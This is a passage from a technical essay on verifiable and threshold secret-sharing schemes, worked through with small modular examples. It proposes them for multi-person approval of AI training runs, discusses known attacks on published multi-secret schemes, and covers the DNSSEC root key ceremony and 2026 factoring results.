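The two results match for a correct share because adding exponents multiplies powers: 2^(7 + 3x) = 2^7 × (2^3)^x. For holder 1, 2^10 = 1024 and 13 × 8 = 104, and both are 12 modulo 23. Her forged share of 4 fails because 2^4 is 16, not 12.

| Share | 2^share (modulo 23) | 13 × 8^x (modulo 23) | Result |
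|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1's true 10 | 12 | 12 | Passes |
| Holder 1's forged 4 | 16 | 12 | Fails |
| Holder 2's true 2 | 4 | 4 | Passes |
| Holder 3's true 5 | 9 | 9 | Passes |
| The dishonest dealer's 9 for holder 3 | 6 | 9 | Fails |

Holders apply the check to their own shares when they receive them, and to each other's when they pool them. The eleven powers are all different, so only one number from 0 to 10 can pass at each position, and a cheater couldn't find another even with unlimited computing power.

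With numbers this small, anyone can find 13 in the list of powers and see that the secret is 7. Real systems use enormous numbers or points on an elliptic curve. Their security depends on the assumption that nobody can recover the exponent in a reasonable time. Recovering it is called the discrete logarithm problem.

The check is also unreliable if the holders have different commitments. A dealer could send holder 3 commitments to another line, along with a share that fits them, and everyone's check would pass. Older versions of the scheme resolve disputes by assuming that most participants are honest, but two people who distrust each other can't assume an honest majority. Chen and Lindell proved a version secure for this case in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* (2024). Each holder sends the others a copy of the commitments received, and stops if any copy differs.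 The dealer must also prove knowledge of the numbers behind the commitments, which some implementations don't require. One uncooperative participant can halt the process, but at this stage that only means starting again.

Publishing 13 lets anyone test a guess at the secret by raising 2 to the guessed value and comparing the result with 13, so the simple version of the scheme is unsuitable for passwords and other guessable secrets. If the secret is a private signing key, however, the published value is the matching public key, which has to be public anyway. This also solves the 2-of-2 problem, because the holders can compare the commitment with the public key that the training cluster will accept.

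### What each scheme assumes

Torben Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (not the Pedersen who wrote the Sandia history), devised commitments that reveal nothing about the secret. They use a second number, h, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g it is. To commit to a secret s, the dealer picks a random masking number t and publishes g^s × h^t. Each holder receives a share of s and a matching share of t, and checks both against the commitments with one equation.

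With h = 3, a secret of 7 and a masking number of 4, the commitment is 2^7 × 3^4, which is 18 modulo 23. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one masking number gives 18, so the commitment reveals nothing about the secret, however powerful the attacker's computer is.

A dealer who knew that 3 equals 2^8 modulo 23 could work out that a secret of 6 with a masking number of 0 also gives 18, and could use such alternatives to issue inconsistent shares that pass every check. Pedersen's scheme therefore needs the discrete logarithm assumption to stop the dealer from cheating, while Feldman's needs it to keep the secret private.

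| Scheme | Privacy of the secret | Protection against bad shares |
|---|---|---|
| Tompa and Woll's repair | Needs no assumption | Needs no assumption against lying holders, apart from a small chance of error, but doesn't protect against the dealer |
| Feldman | Rests on discrete logarithms | Needs no assumption, once all holders have the same commitments |
| Pedersen | Needs no assumption | Rests on discrete logarithms |

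Pedersen also proved that no scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can guarantee both the secrecy of the secret and the consistency of the shares without the assumption. Suppose that even a dealer with unlimited computing power couldn't issue inconsistent shares. Then any share that passes the public check must lead to the true secret. A group one person short of the threshold could recover the secret by trying every possible value for the missing share until one passed. In the Feldman example, holder 1 can do this by testing the numbers from 0 to 10 at position 2 until 2 passes.

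The choice between the two schemes depends on how long the secret must stay secret. Anyone who saves Feldman's commitments today can recover the secret if the discrete logarithm problem later becomes easy. Pedersen's commitments would still hide the secret. The breakthrough would come too late for the dealer to issue inconsistent shares, though a holder could use it to forge a share during recovery. Pedersen's scheme is therefore better for a key that protects model weights for many years. It has no such advantage for a signing key, because an attacker could recover the key from the public key, just as from Feldman's commitments.

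The breakthrough could be a large quantum computer, which would solve the discrete logarithm problem easily. *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme based on a different problem, which is thought to resist quantum computers. The scheme is less efficient than earlier ones, but the extra work should hardly matter for three approvers.

### Creating a key without a dealer

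A dealer whose shares pass every check still knows the whole secret, and anyone who keeps a copy of it can approve runs alone. Pedersen's paper also describes how to create the key without a dealer. Each holder picks a random line and, acting as its dealer, sends the others signed shares. The final key is the sum of the holders' secrets, and each holder's share of it is the sum of the shares she received and the one from her own line.

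| Line chosen by | Line | Share for holder 1 | Share for holder 2 | Share for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 2 + 4x | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Holder 2 | 9 + x | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Holder 3 | 7 + 9x | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum (modulo 11) | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The key and shares are the same as before, but nobody has seen the key, 7. Holder 1 knows only her own line and the numbers in her column. Multiplying the three holders' Feldman commitments modulo 23 gives the commitments to the joint line: 4 × 6 × 13 = 13 for the secret and 16 × 2 × 6 = 8 for the slope.

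Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, found that a few dishonest participants can bias keys made this way, making some more likely than others, though they can't choose the key outright. One way is to wait for everyone else's commitments before settling on their own numbers. Chen and Lindell prevent this by making all participants commit to their values before anyone reveals them. Gennaro and colleagues also showed that, despite the bias, the original method is good enough for a threshold version of Schnorr signatures, a common signature scheme. In a threshold version, the holders sign jointly and never assemble the key.

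The computation is fast. Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Cryptosystems*, report that 16 machines on different continents created a key in 310 milliseconds. For human approvers, who may be in different time zones, how often they have to take part matters more than speed. Chen and Lindell's protocols need each person to connect only twice, and people don't have to connect at the same time. In an extended version, deputies can stay offline throughout because the people taking part can check the deputies' encrypted shares for them.

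Chen and Lindell's protocols also support rules that combine AND, OR and thresholds, such as the earlier rule requiring both an insider and an outsider.

The holders can later replace their shares without a dealer by jointly adding random lines whose secret is 0. To remove an approver, the others do this and don't give that person a new share. They also have to delete their old shares, because in a 2-of-3 scheme any one of those and the former approver's old share can still recover the key.

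Even without a dealer, the approvers still have to trust several things. Each device has to generate truly random numbers and keep them private, and if all three run the same faulty software, comparing results won't reveal the fault. The approvers have to know that each public signature key belongs to the right person. And in a 2-of-3 scheme, any two holders can secretly combine their shares to reconstruct the key and keep it. Any threshold scheme has this last risk, but the others depend on how carefully people handle the devices and keys when they issue the shares.

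### How the internet's root key is handled

DNSSEC, the system of digital signatures that lets computers check that internet address records are genuine, is a working precedent for companies. Its signatures ultimately depend on one root key, which is kept in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules that use the key without exposing it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. ICANN also splits a recovery key among seven volunteers as a backup in case the modules are lost. The officers and volunteers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with the bodies that run the root.

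The policy also requires staff to carry key copies between sites in signed, sealed, tamper-evident bags. If anyone loses track of a copy on the way, the operator must treat the key as compromised. No key goes into use until every copy has arrived. The volunteers must prove once a year that they still have their shares. The public policy gives the PIN for every smartcard, 11223344, so security depends on who has the cards and who observes their use.

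The officers normally meet four times a year. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) documents the 12 November meeting in Culpeper, Virginia, which was scheduled for four and a half hours. IANA streamed it live and published the script, an annotated copy, footage from three cameras, the computer logs, and the signing computer's software with its hash. The agenda for the August ceremony in California included destroying two old modules, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate of their destruction.

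Even with this much preparation, ceremonies rarely go exactly to plan. A crypto officer writing in 2025 for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described the latest ceremony as the first in two years with no exceptions to the script. An AI company should also expect exceptions and give the witnesses a place to record them.

Replacing a key takes much longer than a ceremony. The operator creates the new key, publishes it in advance, switches to it and then revokes the old one. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that ICANN switched to its new key on schedule on 11 October 2026, though some systems were reportedly affected. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. If a training cluster accepted both old and new approval keys for months, former approvers could keep approving runs, so the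 company would want a much shorter overlap.

IANA's policy is a limited precedent because it relies on witnesses and sealed bags and does not require a cryptographic check, such as Feldman's, on individual shares. Like the nuclear code locks, it also offers no model for judging whether a run is wise.

### An issuing ceremony for three approvers

Suppose two company officers and an outside auditor want a 2-of-3 signing key with no dealer. The illustrative ceremony below combines Chen and Lindell's protocol with IANA's practices. No AI company is known to have held such a ceremony.

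| Step | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company publishes the script, the values of g and the modulus, and the software's hash. | Each approver hashes the software on her own device. | The hashes differ. |
| 2. The approvers exchange public signature keys in person. | Each reads her key's hash aloud while the others compare it with their copy. | Someone has a different key. |
| 3. Each device draws a random line and publishes a hash of its Feldman commitments. | All three approvers have the same three hashes. | A hash is missing or differs between devices. |
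| 4. Each device reveals its commitments and proves that it knows the numbers behind them. | The commitments match the hashes, the proofs are valid, and everyone has the same list. | Someone changed a commitment or sent different people different ones. |
| 5. Each device privately sends a signed share to each of the others. | Each recipient tests the share against the sender's commitments. | The two sides of the equation differ, like 16 and 12 for the forged share. |
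| 6. Each device adds up its shares and computes the joint public key. | All three devices show the same public key. | The keys differ. |
| 7. Each of the three possible pairs signs a harmless test message. | All three signatures are valid under the joint public key. | A pair can't produce a valid signature. |

Step 7 would catch the auditor's useless share even if someone had skipped the earlier checks, as long as the test includes both pairs she belongs to. Each pair should sign jointly, without rebuilding the key.

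If any check fails, the approvers stop, record the failure, delete their numbers and start again from step 1. Restarting only takes extra time, because the training cluster doesn't yet accept the key. In step 5, the recipient of a bad share can also publish it with the sender's signature so that others can check the complaint. The company should add the joint public key to the cluster only after all seven steps have succeeded and the approvers have stored their shares.

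The approvers can improve on IANA's yearly inventory with a monthly check. Anyone can compute the public value for holder 1's share from the commitments, and in the small example it is 12. Holder 1 can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that she still knows the matching exponent, 10, without revealing it. If the company asks for this proof every month, a missing answer will alert it to a lost share before an approval depends on that share.

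## Using one share for many separate approvals

If an approver has to reveal her share to approve a training run, she can use it safely only once. Suppose holders 1 and 2 from the earlier examples send their shares, 10 and 2, to a machine that rebuilds the key, 7. Anyone who records both shares can rebuild the key later and use it to approve other runs. The company could issue new shares for every decision, but with three approvers and forty decisions a year, it would have to deliver, check, store and destroy 120 shares a year.

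Approvers who jointly hold a signing key avoid this, because they sign without ever assembling the key. With Schnorr signatures, however, they must coordinate every time to exchange fresh random values. In multi-secret sharing, each approver instead keeps one lasting share, computes a one-time value from it for each decision, and reveals only that value.

### One-time values that others can check

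The simplest one-time value is a hash of the share together with a public serial number. *Verifiable multi-secret sharing based on LFSR sequences* (Hu, Liao and Cheng, 2012) describes a 2004 scheme by Yang, Chang and Hwang that works roughly like this. Nobody can recover the share from the hash, but only the holder can check that the hash is correct, so a holder can submit a made-up number.

Raising a public number to the power of the share solves this. With large numbers, the result is just as hard to reverse, and others can test it against a public key, much as they test shares against Feldman's commitments. Chang, Hwang and Yang built a complete system this way in *An improvement on the Lin–Wu (t, n) threshold verifiable multi-secret sharing scheme* (2005). The dealer posts all the public numbers on a notice board that only the dealer can edit.

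The example below uses the familiar line 7 + 3x but works modulo N = 7 × 23 = 161. Powers of 2 modulo 161 repeat every 33 steps, so exponents wrap around modulo 33. The dealer publishes 161 but keeps its factors secret, which also keeps the 33 secret.

1. The dealer picks two exponents that cancel each other out, e = 29 and d = 41. Raising a power of 2 to the 29th power and then to the 41st gives back the original number. The dealer publishes e and keeps d secret.
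2. The dealer posts the check vector, which commits to the line: 2^7 = 128 and 2^3 = 8.
3. The dealer privately sends each holder a share. The points on the line are 10, 13 and 16. The dealer divides each by a number that depends on the holders' positions, because holders who don't know the 33 couldn't do that division themselves. The resulting shares are 5, 20 and 8. Each holder tests her share against the check vector, and the dealer posts her public key, which is 2 to the power of her share: 32, 144 and 95.
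4. For each secret, the dealer posts a ticket. The dealer picks a random r, here 14, and computes C = 2^(14 × 41) = 142. The secret, 45, goes behind a mask, C^7 = 100. Exclusive-or, an operation that flips the bits of one number wherever the other has a 1, turns 45 and 100 into 73. The ticket consists of 14, 142 and 73.
5. To approve, holder 1 releases 142^5 = 81 and holder 2 releases 142^20 = 151.
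6. Anyone can check holder 1's value by raising it to the power e and comparing the result with her public key raised to the power r. Here 81^29 and 32^14 are both 16. A false value of 82 would give 101.
7. The holders compute 81^4 × 151 = 100, which is the mask. Applying exclusive-or to 100 and 73 gives back the secret, 45.

The check in step 6 works because e and d cancel. Holder 1's value is 2^(14 × 41 × 5), and raising it to the 29th power leaves 2^(14 × 5), which is her public key to the 14th power. In step 7, the powers 4 and 1 depend only on the holders' positions. Since 4 × 5 + 1 × 20 = 40, which is 7 modulo 33, the product equals C^7.

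The shares 5 and 20 never leave their holders' devices. To add another decision, the dealer posts three more numbers, and the holders don't have to do anything until they vote.

### Tickets for training runs, and the person who issues them

In an approval system, each ticket would stand for one training run or one release. The hidden 45 might be the start code for a run in January, and another ticket would hide the code for a release in March. Two approvers who release their values for the January ticket would recover that code, but those values wouldn't work with the March ticket.

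The link between a ticket and its run is weak, though, because none of the ticket's three numbers depends on the approval package. If the dealer swaps the codes for a small test run and a very large one, the approvers will start the large run believing they have approved the test. They could insist that the dealer compute r from the hash of the package, and anyone can check that C matches r, but they can't see which code is behind the mask until they have opened it.

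The dealer also knows every start code and can prevent a run by not issuing a ticket. Using d, the dealer can compute any approver's one-time value from her public key. For holder 1, this gives 32^(14 × 41) = 81, the same value she would release. So the check in step 6 shows that a value is correct but not that the approver released it. Chang and colleagues' defence against forged values also assumes that only the dealer can change the board, since a cheater who could replace a public key could make a false value pass.

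The 2-of-3 rule is therefore misleading. Any two approvers can act once the dealer has issued a ticket, and the dealer can act alone at any time. In a company, the dealer would probably be whoever administers the key system, which is the kind of insider a two-person rule is meant to restrain.

### How one approval opens every other ticket

The scheme also has a flaw that makes it unusable for approvals, even with an honest dealer. Every mask is a power of the same master value, 2^(7 × 41), which is 25 in the example. The mask on the first ticket is 25^14 = 100, and the first number in the check vector is 25^29 = 128.

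Anyone who has seen the first ticket opened therefore knows both the 14th power of the master value, 100, and the 29th power, 128. Because 29 = 2 × 14 + 1, they can find the master value by dividing 128 by 100^2. Modulo 161, 100^2 is 18, and 128 ÷ 18 is 25. They can then remove the mask from any other ticket without help. For example, a ticket with r = 6 has the mask 25^6, which is 64 modulo 161.

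The trick works whenever r and e have no common factor, because the extended Euclidean algorithm then finds the right combination of powers. When e is prime, as it usually is in practice, the trick fails only if r is a multiple of e. In that case the mask is a power of 128, which anyone can compute without seeing any ticket opened.

Chang and colleagues argued that, to find another secret, a participant who had already seen some would have to extract a root modulo N, which is believed to be as hard as factoring N. That is true if she has only one power of the master value, but the check vector gives her a second.

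For an AI company, this means that after two approvers properly start one run, either of them can alone start every other run for which the board holds a ticket. Anyone else who learned the first start code can do the same.

### Repairs and new attacks

Other schemes of this kind failed before and after this one. Lein Harn proposed a checkable multi-secret scheme in 1995. In Chang and colleagues' account, each participant had to check her own share by doing one exponentiation for every group just large enough to recover a secret. For Shamir's eleven scientists with a threshold of six, that would be 462 exponentiations. The dealer also couldn't add secrets later.

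Lin and Wu fixed both problems in 1999 and presented their scheme as secure against cheating participants. *Comment on Lin-Wu (t, n)-threshold verifiable multisecret sharing scheme* (He and Wu, 2001) showed that a participant could still cheat and might end up as the only one with the secret. Tompa and Woll had described the same theft in 1988.

Chang and colleagues set out to repair Lin and Wu's scheme. The same year, *A Secure and Efficient (t, n) Threshold Verifiable Multi-secret Sharing Scheme* (Huang, Zhang and Xie, 2005) presented a conspiracy attack on the repaired scheme and offered a replacement. *Analysis and improvement on CHY (t,n) threshold verifiable multi-secret sharing scheme* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2010) also found the repaired scheme's shared secrets insecure and proposed another improvement. *A Secure Threshold Multi-Secret Sharing Scheme* (Huang, Liu and colleagues,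 2006) described two methods of cheating that damaged several schemes of this type to varying degrees.

A second family of schemes did no better against dishonest dealers. Shao and Cao (2005), in *A new efficient (t,n) verifiable multi-secret sharing (VMSS) based on YCH scheme*, added checks to the 2004 hash-like scheme, using discrete logarithms instead of factoring, but their version still needed a private channel from the dealer to each participant. Later designs removed the channel by letting participants choose their own shares. Hu and colleagues, whose scheme does this, concluded that the dealer therefore can't cheat.

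That conclusion doesn't follow, because in their first scheme the dealer still publishes a correction number for each participant, which moves her self-chosen share onto the right curve. The scheme doesn't check that the corrections all lead to the same curve. With a 2-of-3 rule, a dealer could publish a bad correction for the outside auditor, making her share as useless as the false 9 in the earlier example.

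Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2016), in *Attacks to some verifiable multi-secret sharing schemes and two improved schemes*, found that several published schemes couldn't withstand some forms of cheating by the dealer. Yang and Fu (2020), in *New (k,l,m)-verifiable multi-secret sharing schemes based on XTR public key system*, identify two of these schemes, one in which participants choose their own shares and another by Dehkordi and Mashhadi. They add that two later designs by Dehkordi and Mashhadi have the same defect, and propose two new schemes.

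These papers' security arguments help to explain the record. Chang and colleagues list four attacks and explain why each should fail, and Hu and colleagues do much the same. Such a list can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Hu and colleagues also base the safety of reusing shares on the claim that the discrete logarithm problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check. Nobody has shown this, and most researchers doubt it. Even if it were true, it would be little evidence that typical keys are secure, because an NP-complete problem can be easy in most cases.

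A modern security proof shows that any successful attack could be used to solve a recognised hard problem, so it doesn't depend on anticipating each attack. Such proofs sometimes contain mistakes or leave out something that matters in practice. A company choosing a scheme should insist on such a proof and on years of scrutiny by people with no stake in the design.

The efficiency gains promoted in many of these papers should carry almost no weight. Chang and colleagues' scheme needs three public numbers per secret, while an earlier scheme needed two more than the number of participants. With three approvers, that means three numbers per training run instead of five.

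### What the factoring records mean for old key sizes

Chang and colleagues' scheme, like several later ones, also fails if somebody factors N. An attacker can use the factors to compute d, then raise the first number in the check vector to the power d to get the master value (128^41 = 25) without waiting for an approved run.

Factoring became noticeably easier in practice in 2026. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) challenge number, in September. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record was broken again sixteen days later, with an 896-bit number. Stephen Weis of Anthropic published that number's two factors in *RSA-896* (2026).

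Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs), without improving the underlying method. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. It ran on up to 2,048 GPUs in the gaps between other jobs, according to a Japanese summary, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026). Weis concluded that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPUs, but that 2048-bit keys are unaffected.

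*Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous tracking site, uses the standard formula for the method's running time to estimate that factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. That would be about 900 GPU-years, or a little over three days on 100,000 GPUs. The real time would be longer because one stage of the calculation is hard to spread over so many machines. A 2048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896.

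Old key sizes are a particular problem for AI approvals because the company that needs approval for its training runs also owns the GPUs. An employee who can run low-priority jobs on an idle cluster might be able to break a 1024-bit approval system. The multi-secret papers come from a period when 1024 bits was an ordinary size, and Hu and colleagues still used it for their comparisons in 2012, so anyone who implements a scheme with its published parameters will get a key that is too short.

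### A key for one approval package only

The useful part of Chang and colleagues' design is the one-time value, which is a public number raised to the power of a long-term share. Most of the design's problems come from the dealer, who chooses the public number and uses the one-time value to hide secrets. In standard threshold cryptography, the approvers can instead compute the public number themselves from the approval package.

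The construction dates from 1999, when Moni Naor, Benny Pinkas and Omer Reingold used it in *Distributed Pseudo-Random Functions and KDCs* to let a group of servers generate encryption keys jointly. Christian Cachin, Klaus Kursawe and Victor Shoup used a version with proofs of correctness in *Random Oracles in Constantinople* (2000) to let networked computers generate a shared random bit. Applying it to AI training runs is only a proposal.

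This example again uses arithmetic modulo 23, with a joint key of 7 and shares of 10, 2 and 5. Each approver's device hashes the package and converts the result into one of the eleven powers of 2, for example by squaring it. If the hash is 7, then H = 7^2 = 49, which is 3 modulo 23.

Holder 1 releases H^10 = 3^10 = 8 (mod 23), and holder 2 releases H^2 = 3^2 = 9. On the line 7 + 3x, the value at 0 is twice the value at 1 minus the value at 2. The same relation holds among the exponents, so the key for this package is 8^2 ÷ 9 = 18 ÷ 9 = 2 (mod 23). That equals 3^7, the hashed package raised to the joint key, although nobody has reconstructed the joint key, 7.

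If somebody changes the compute budget, the package has a different hash. Suppose H is now 6.

| Package | H | Holder 1 releases H^10 | Holder 2 releases H^2 | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8^2 ÷ 9 = 2 |
| Changed compute budget | 6 | 4 | 13 | 4^2 ÷ 13 = 3 |

Values for different packages don't combine into a valid key. If holder 1 approves the original and holder 2 approves the changed version, their values give 8^2 ÷ 13 = 12, which is neither package's key. Any other pair of holders who approve the original will also get 2. Holders 2 and 3, for instance, release 9 and 13, and 9^3 ÷ 13^2 = 2.

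### Proving that a released value is correct

Holder 1 also has to show that her 8 is correct without revealing her share. Her public value, 2^10 = 12, follows from the Feldman commitments, so she needs to prove that the exponent linking 2 to 12 is the same one that links 3 to 8. David Chaum and Torben Pedersen published a proof of this type in 1992. It has three steps:

1. Holder 1 picks a random number, say 6, and publishes 2^6 = 18 and 3^6 = 16.
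2. Her device hashes all the public numbers to get a challenge, which she therefore can't choose freely. Say it is 2.
3. She publishes the response 6 + 2 × 10 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11.

Anyone can now make two checks. The first compares 2^4 with 18 × 12^2, and both are 16. The second compares 3^4 with 16 × 8^2, and both are 12. If she had submitted 9 instead of 8 and faced the same challenge, the second check would have failed, because 12 doesn't equal 8. The random 6 keeps the response from revealing her share, but she must never use the same random number for two different challenges, because anyone could calculate her share from the two responses.

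A cheater who guessed the challenge in advance could prepare a false proof that would pass, so real systems need far more than eleven possible challenges.

Each approver can release her value and proof once she finishes her review, without waiting for the others or exchanging messages with them. This is the main practical advantage over joint Schnorr signatures.

### Where the package-bound key can still fail

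The scheme is secure only if nobody knows which power of 2 equals H. In the example, H is 3, which is 2^8. Someone who knows this can raise the joint public key, 13, to the 8th power and get 2, the key for the package, without any approvals. A careless programmer could reveal the exponent by computing H as 2 raised to the power of the hash, since anyone can compute the hash. Squaring the hash instead avoids this problem, and real systems use established methods for turning a hash into a point on an elliptic curve.

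If H is chosen properly, the package's key stays secret under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that someone who knows only H, 2 and 2 raised to the joint key cannot feasibly compute H raised to the joint key. This is somewhat stronger than assuming that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Seeing the keys for a hundred approved packages doesn't help an attacker find the key for the next one, because nobody can construct a new package whose hash is a useful combination of old hashes.

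A package's key never changes, so anyone who has seen it can present it again. To limit each package to one start, the enforcement point must record which packages it has already used, and each package needs its own serial number.

The enforcement point should also require two released values with their proofs, not just the key. Once holder 1 has published her 8, holder 2 can compute the key without publishing his 9. If the enforcement point accepted the key alone, the run would start with no evidence of who the second approver was.

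The key is awkward for encrypting model weights in advance, because whoever encrypts them needs the key first. The approvers would have to derive it once to encrypt the weights, then trust the encrypting machine to erase its copy.

A reusable share is also a better target for thieves than a single-use one, since two stolen shares unlock every future package. Replacing the shares regularly, while keeping the same joint key, gives a thief who has stolen one share less time to steal the other.

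### If discrete logarithms become easier

Anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could recover each approver's share from her public value. This risk became more concrete on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

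Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected systems or explained whether the weaknesses break them or only reduce their safety margin. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem covers "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). If that assumption is correct, the problem affects both the factoring-based multi-secret schemes and the usual elliptic-curve version of the package-bound key.

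The security of post-quantum systems is also open to question. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers reviewed separate findings by Anthropic on lattices, the mathematics behind several of NIST's new standards. They judged that the new attack requires far too much computation to threaten the standards at present, but expected researchers to improve it. They encouraged organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics, and recommended designing systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly.

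An approval system can follow this advice with fairly little extra work. Each approver would add an ordinary post-quantum signature on the package's hash to her package-bound value, and the enforcement point would require both. An attacker would then have to break two unrelated systems to forge an approval. A company that only needs permission to start a run, not a decryption key, could use the approvers' individual signatures alone.

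## Proving who submitted a false share

When a submitted value fails its check, the approvers know that something is wrong, and an honest approver may also know who submitted it. Proving the submitter's identity to an outsider, such as an auditor or a court, is harder, and a scheme that lets approvers detect a false value and identify who submitted it doesn't necessarily let them prove it.

Proof matters most when the two sides are unequal in power. *Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) describes a powerful company that cheats a private citizen during a cryptographic exchange. The citizen detects the cheating, but a judge has no reason to believe her, because she could have fabricated the exchange to damage the company. An outside auditor who accuses an AI company's officer of submitting a false share would have the same problem.

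Public proof is also a stronger deterrent. In Asharov and Orlandi's model, a selfish participant stays honest if the chance of being caught exceeds this ratio:

(value of successful cheating − value of honesty) ÷ (value of successful cheating − value of being caught)

Suppose, using invented payoffs, that honesty is worth 0 to a participant and successful cheating is worth 10. If only the other participant finds out, being caught is worth −5, and the chance of detection has to exceed 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, to deter her. If everyone finds out, being caught is worth −90, and the chance has to exceed only 10 ÷ 100, or 10%.

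### How an honest holder can identify the cheater

Tompa and Woll's repair of Shamir's scheme reveals that someone cheated but not who. Brickell and Stinson (1990), in *The Detection of Cheaters in Threshold Schemes*, which they presented at a 1988 conference, let every honest holder identify the cheater without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard. For a threshold of two, a version of their scheme works as follows:

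1. The dealer hides the secret where a line crosses the vertical axis, as before, but gives each holder a point at a random position that the others don't know. On the line 7 + 3x modulo 11, holder 1 might get (4, 8), holder 2 (9, 1) and holder 3 (6, 3).
2. The dealer picks a secret checking slope for each holder, which can be anything except the real line's slope of 3. Say holder 2's checking slope is 5.
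3. The dealer draws a line with that slope through each of the other holders' points and gives these check lines to holder 2. The one through holder 1's point is 10 + 5x, and the one through holder 3's point is 6 + 5x.
4. When holder 1 submits a point, holder 2 tests whether it lies on 10 + 5x. Her true point passes because 10 + 5 × 4 = 30, which is 8 modulo 11.

If holder 1 submits (5, 6) instead, the test fails, because the check line has the value 2 at position 5. Holder 2 then knows that holder 1's point is false.

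A false point passes only if the line joining it to her true point has holder 2's checking slope. That slope could be any of ten numbers, and she doesn't know which, so her chance of deceiving him is 1 in 10. With a prime q in place of 11, an honest holder accepts a single forgery with probability 1/(q − 1).

This holds even if everyone else conspires against one honest holder. With w holders and a threshold of t, the chance that at least one forgery gets past him is at most:

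(w − t + 1) ÷ (q − 1)

The conspirators' best strategy is to leave t − 2 of their shares unchanged and forge the other w − t + 1, so that each forgery guesses a different checking slope. In the 2-of-3 example, two forgeries give them a 2 in 10 chance of success. With a 128-bit prime, their chance is at most about 1 in 2^127.

The check lines reveal a little about the secret. For example, holder 2 can rule out 10 as the secret, because holder 1's point would then have to be on the vertical axis, which the dealer doesn't allow. In total, he can rule out three of the eleven possible secrets. If there were 2^128 possible secrets, ruling out three wouldn't help him.

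### A dealer who helps the cheater

Brickell and Stinson also give the holders a way to test the dealer. The dealer applies a random transformation to all the points and gives each holder the transformed version of that holder's point. A coin toss then decides whether the dealer must reveal the transformation or the line through the transformed points. If the original points aren't all on one line, the dealer can prepare for either demand but not both. Each round has a 50% chance of exposing a dishonest dealer, who survives 50 rounds with a probability of 1 in 2^50.

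This test doesn't help if the dealer is working with one of the holders. Suppose the points are all correct, but the dealer tells holder 1 that holder 2's point is (9, 1) and that holder 2 will check her point against the line 10 + 5x. She submits (5, 2), which is on that line, so he accepts it. The line through (5, 2) and (9, 1) crosses the axis at 6, so he recovers 6 instead of 7. She can make him recover almost any secret by choosing a different point on the check line.

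This is a realistic weakness in a company, where the dealer and the cheater might be colleagues. Feldman's commitments avoid it because their check doesn't depend on hidden information.

### Why an auditor can't settle a dispute between two approvers

Holder 2 couldn't prove that holder 1 submitted a false share by showing an auditor the check line and the point that missed it, because holder 2 could have invented a line that misses holder 1's true point.

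*On Cheater Identifiable Secret Sharing Schemes Secure Against Rushing Adversary* (Xu, Morozov and Takagi, 2013) distinguishes private from public identification of cheaters. In private identification, each holder trusts the share they received from the dealer and uses it to judge the others. In public identification, the procedure treats every share as equally trustworthy, so an outsider can run it.

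Public identification from the shares alone needs an honest majority among the people taking part. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Seyalioglu (2012), in *Identifying Cheaters without an Honest Majority*, show why. With two approvers, the argument is as follows:

1. The auditor knows the dealer's method, which is public, but not the secret or the random numbers the dealer used.
2. Holder 1 can run the same method herself on a secret of her choice. This gives her a complete set of new shares, including any check data.
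3. She submits her share from that set, and holder 2 submits his real share. The auditor sees two shares from two unrelated runs.
4. If holder 2 had cheated in the same way, the auditor would also have seen two shares from two unrelated runs.
5. The shares don't show which run was the dealer's. Any rule the auditor uses must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

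With Shamir's scheme modulo 11, the two cases might look like this:

| Who cheats | The dealer's run | The cheater's own run | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | Secret 7, shares 10 and 2 | Secret 1, which gives holder 1 a share of 4 | 4 and 2 |
| Holder 2 | Secret 1, shares 4 and 7 | Secret 7, which gives holder 2 a share of 2 | 4 and 2 |

The auditor has only two people accusing each other, and no rule for deciding between them is better than a coin toss. Ishai and colleagues' theorem shows that in any group where half or more of the participants may cheat, no scheme can reduce the failure rate to even one in four, however long the shares are.

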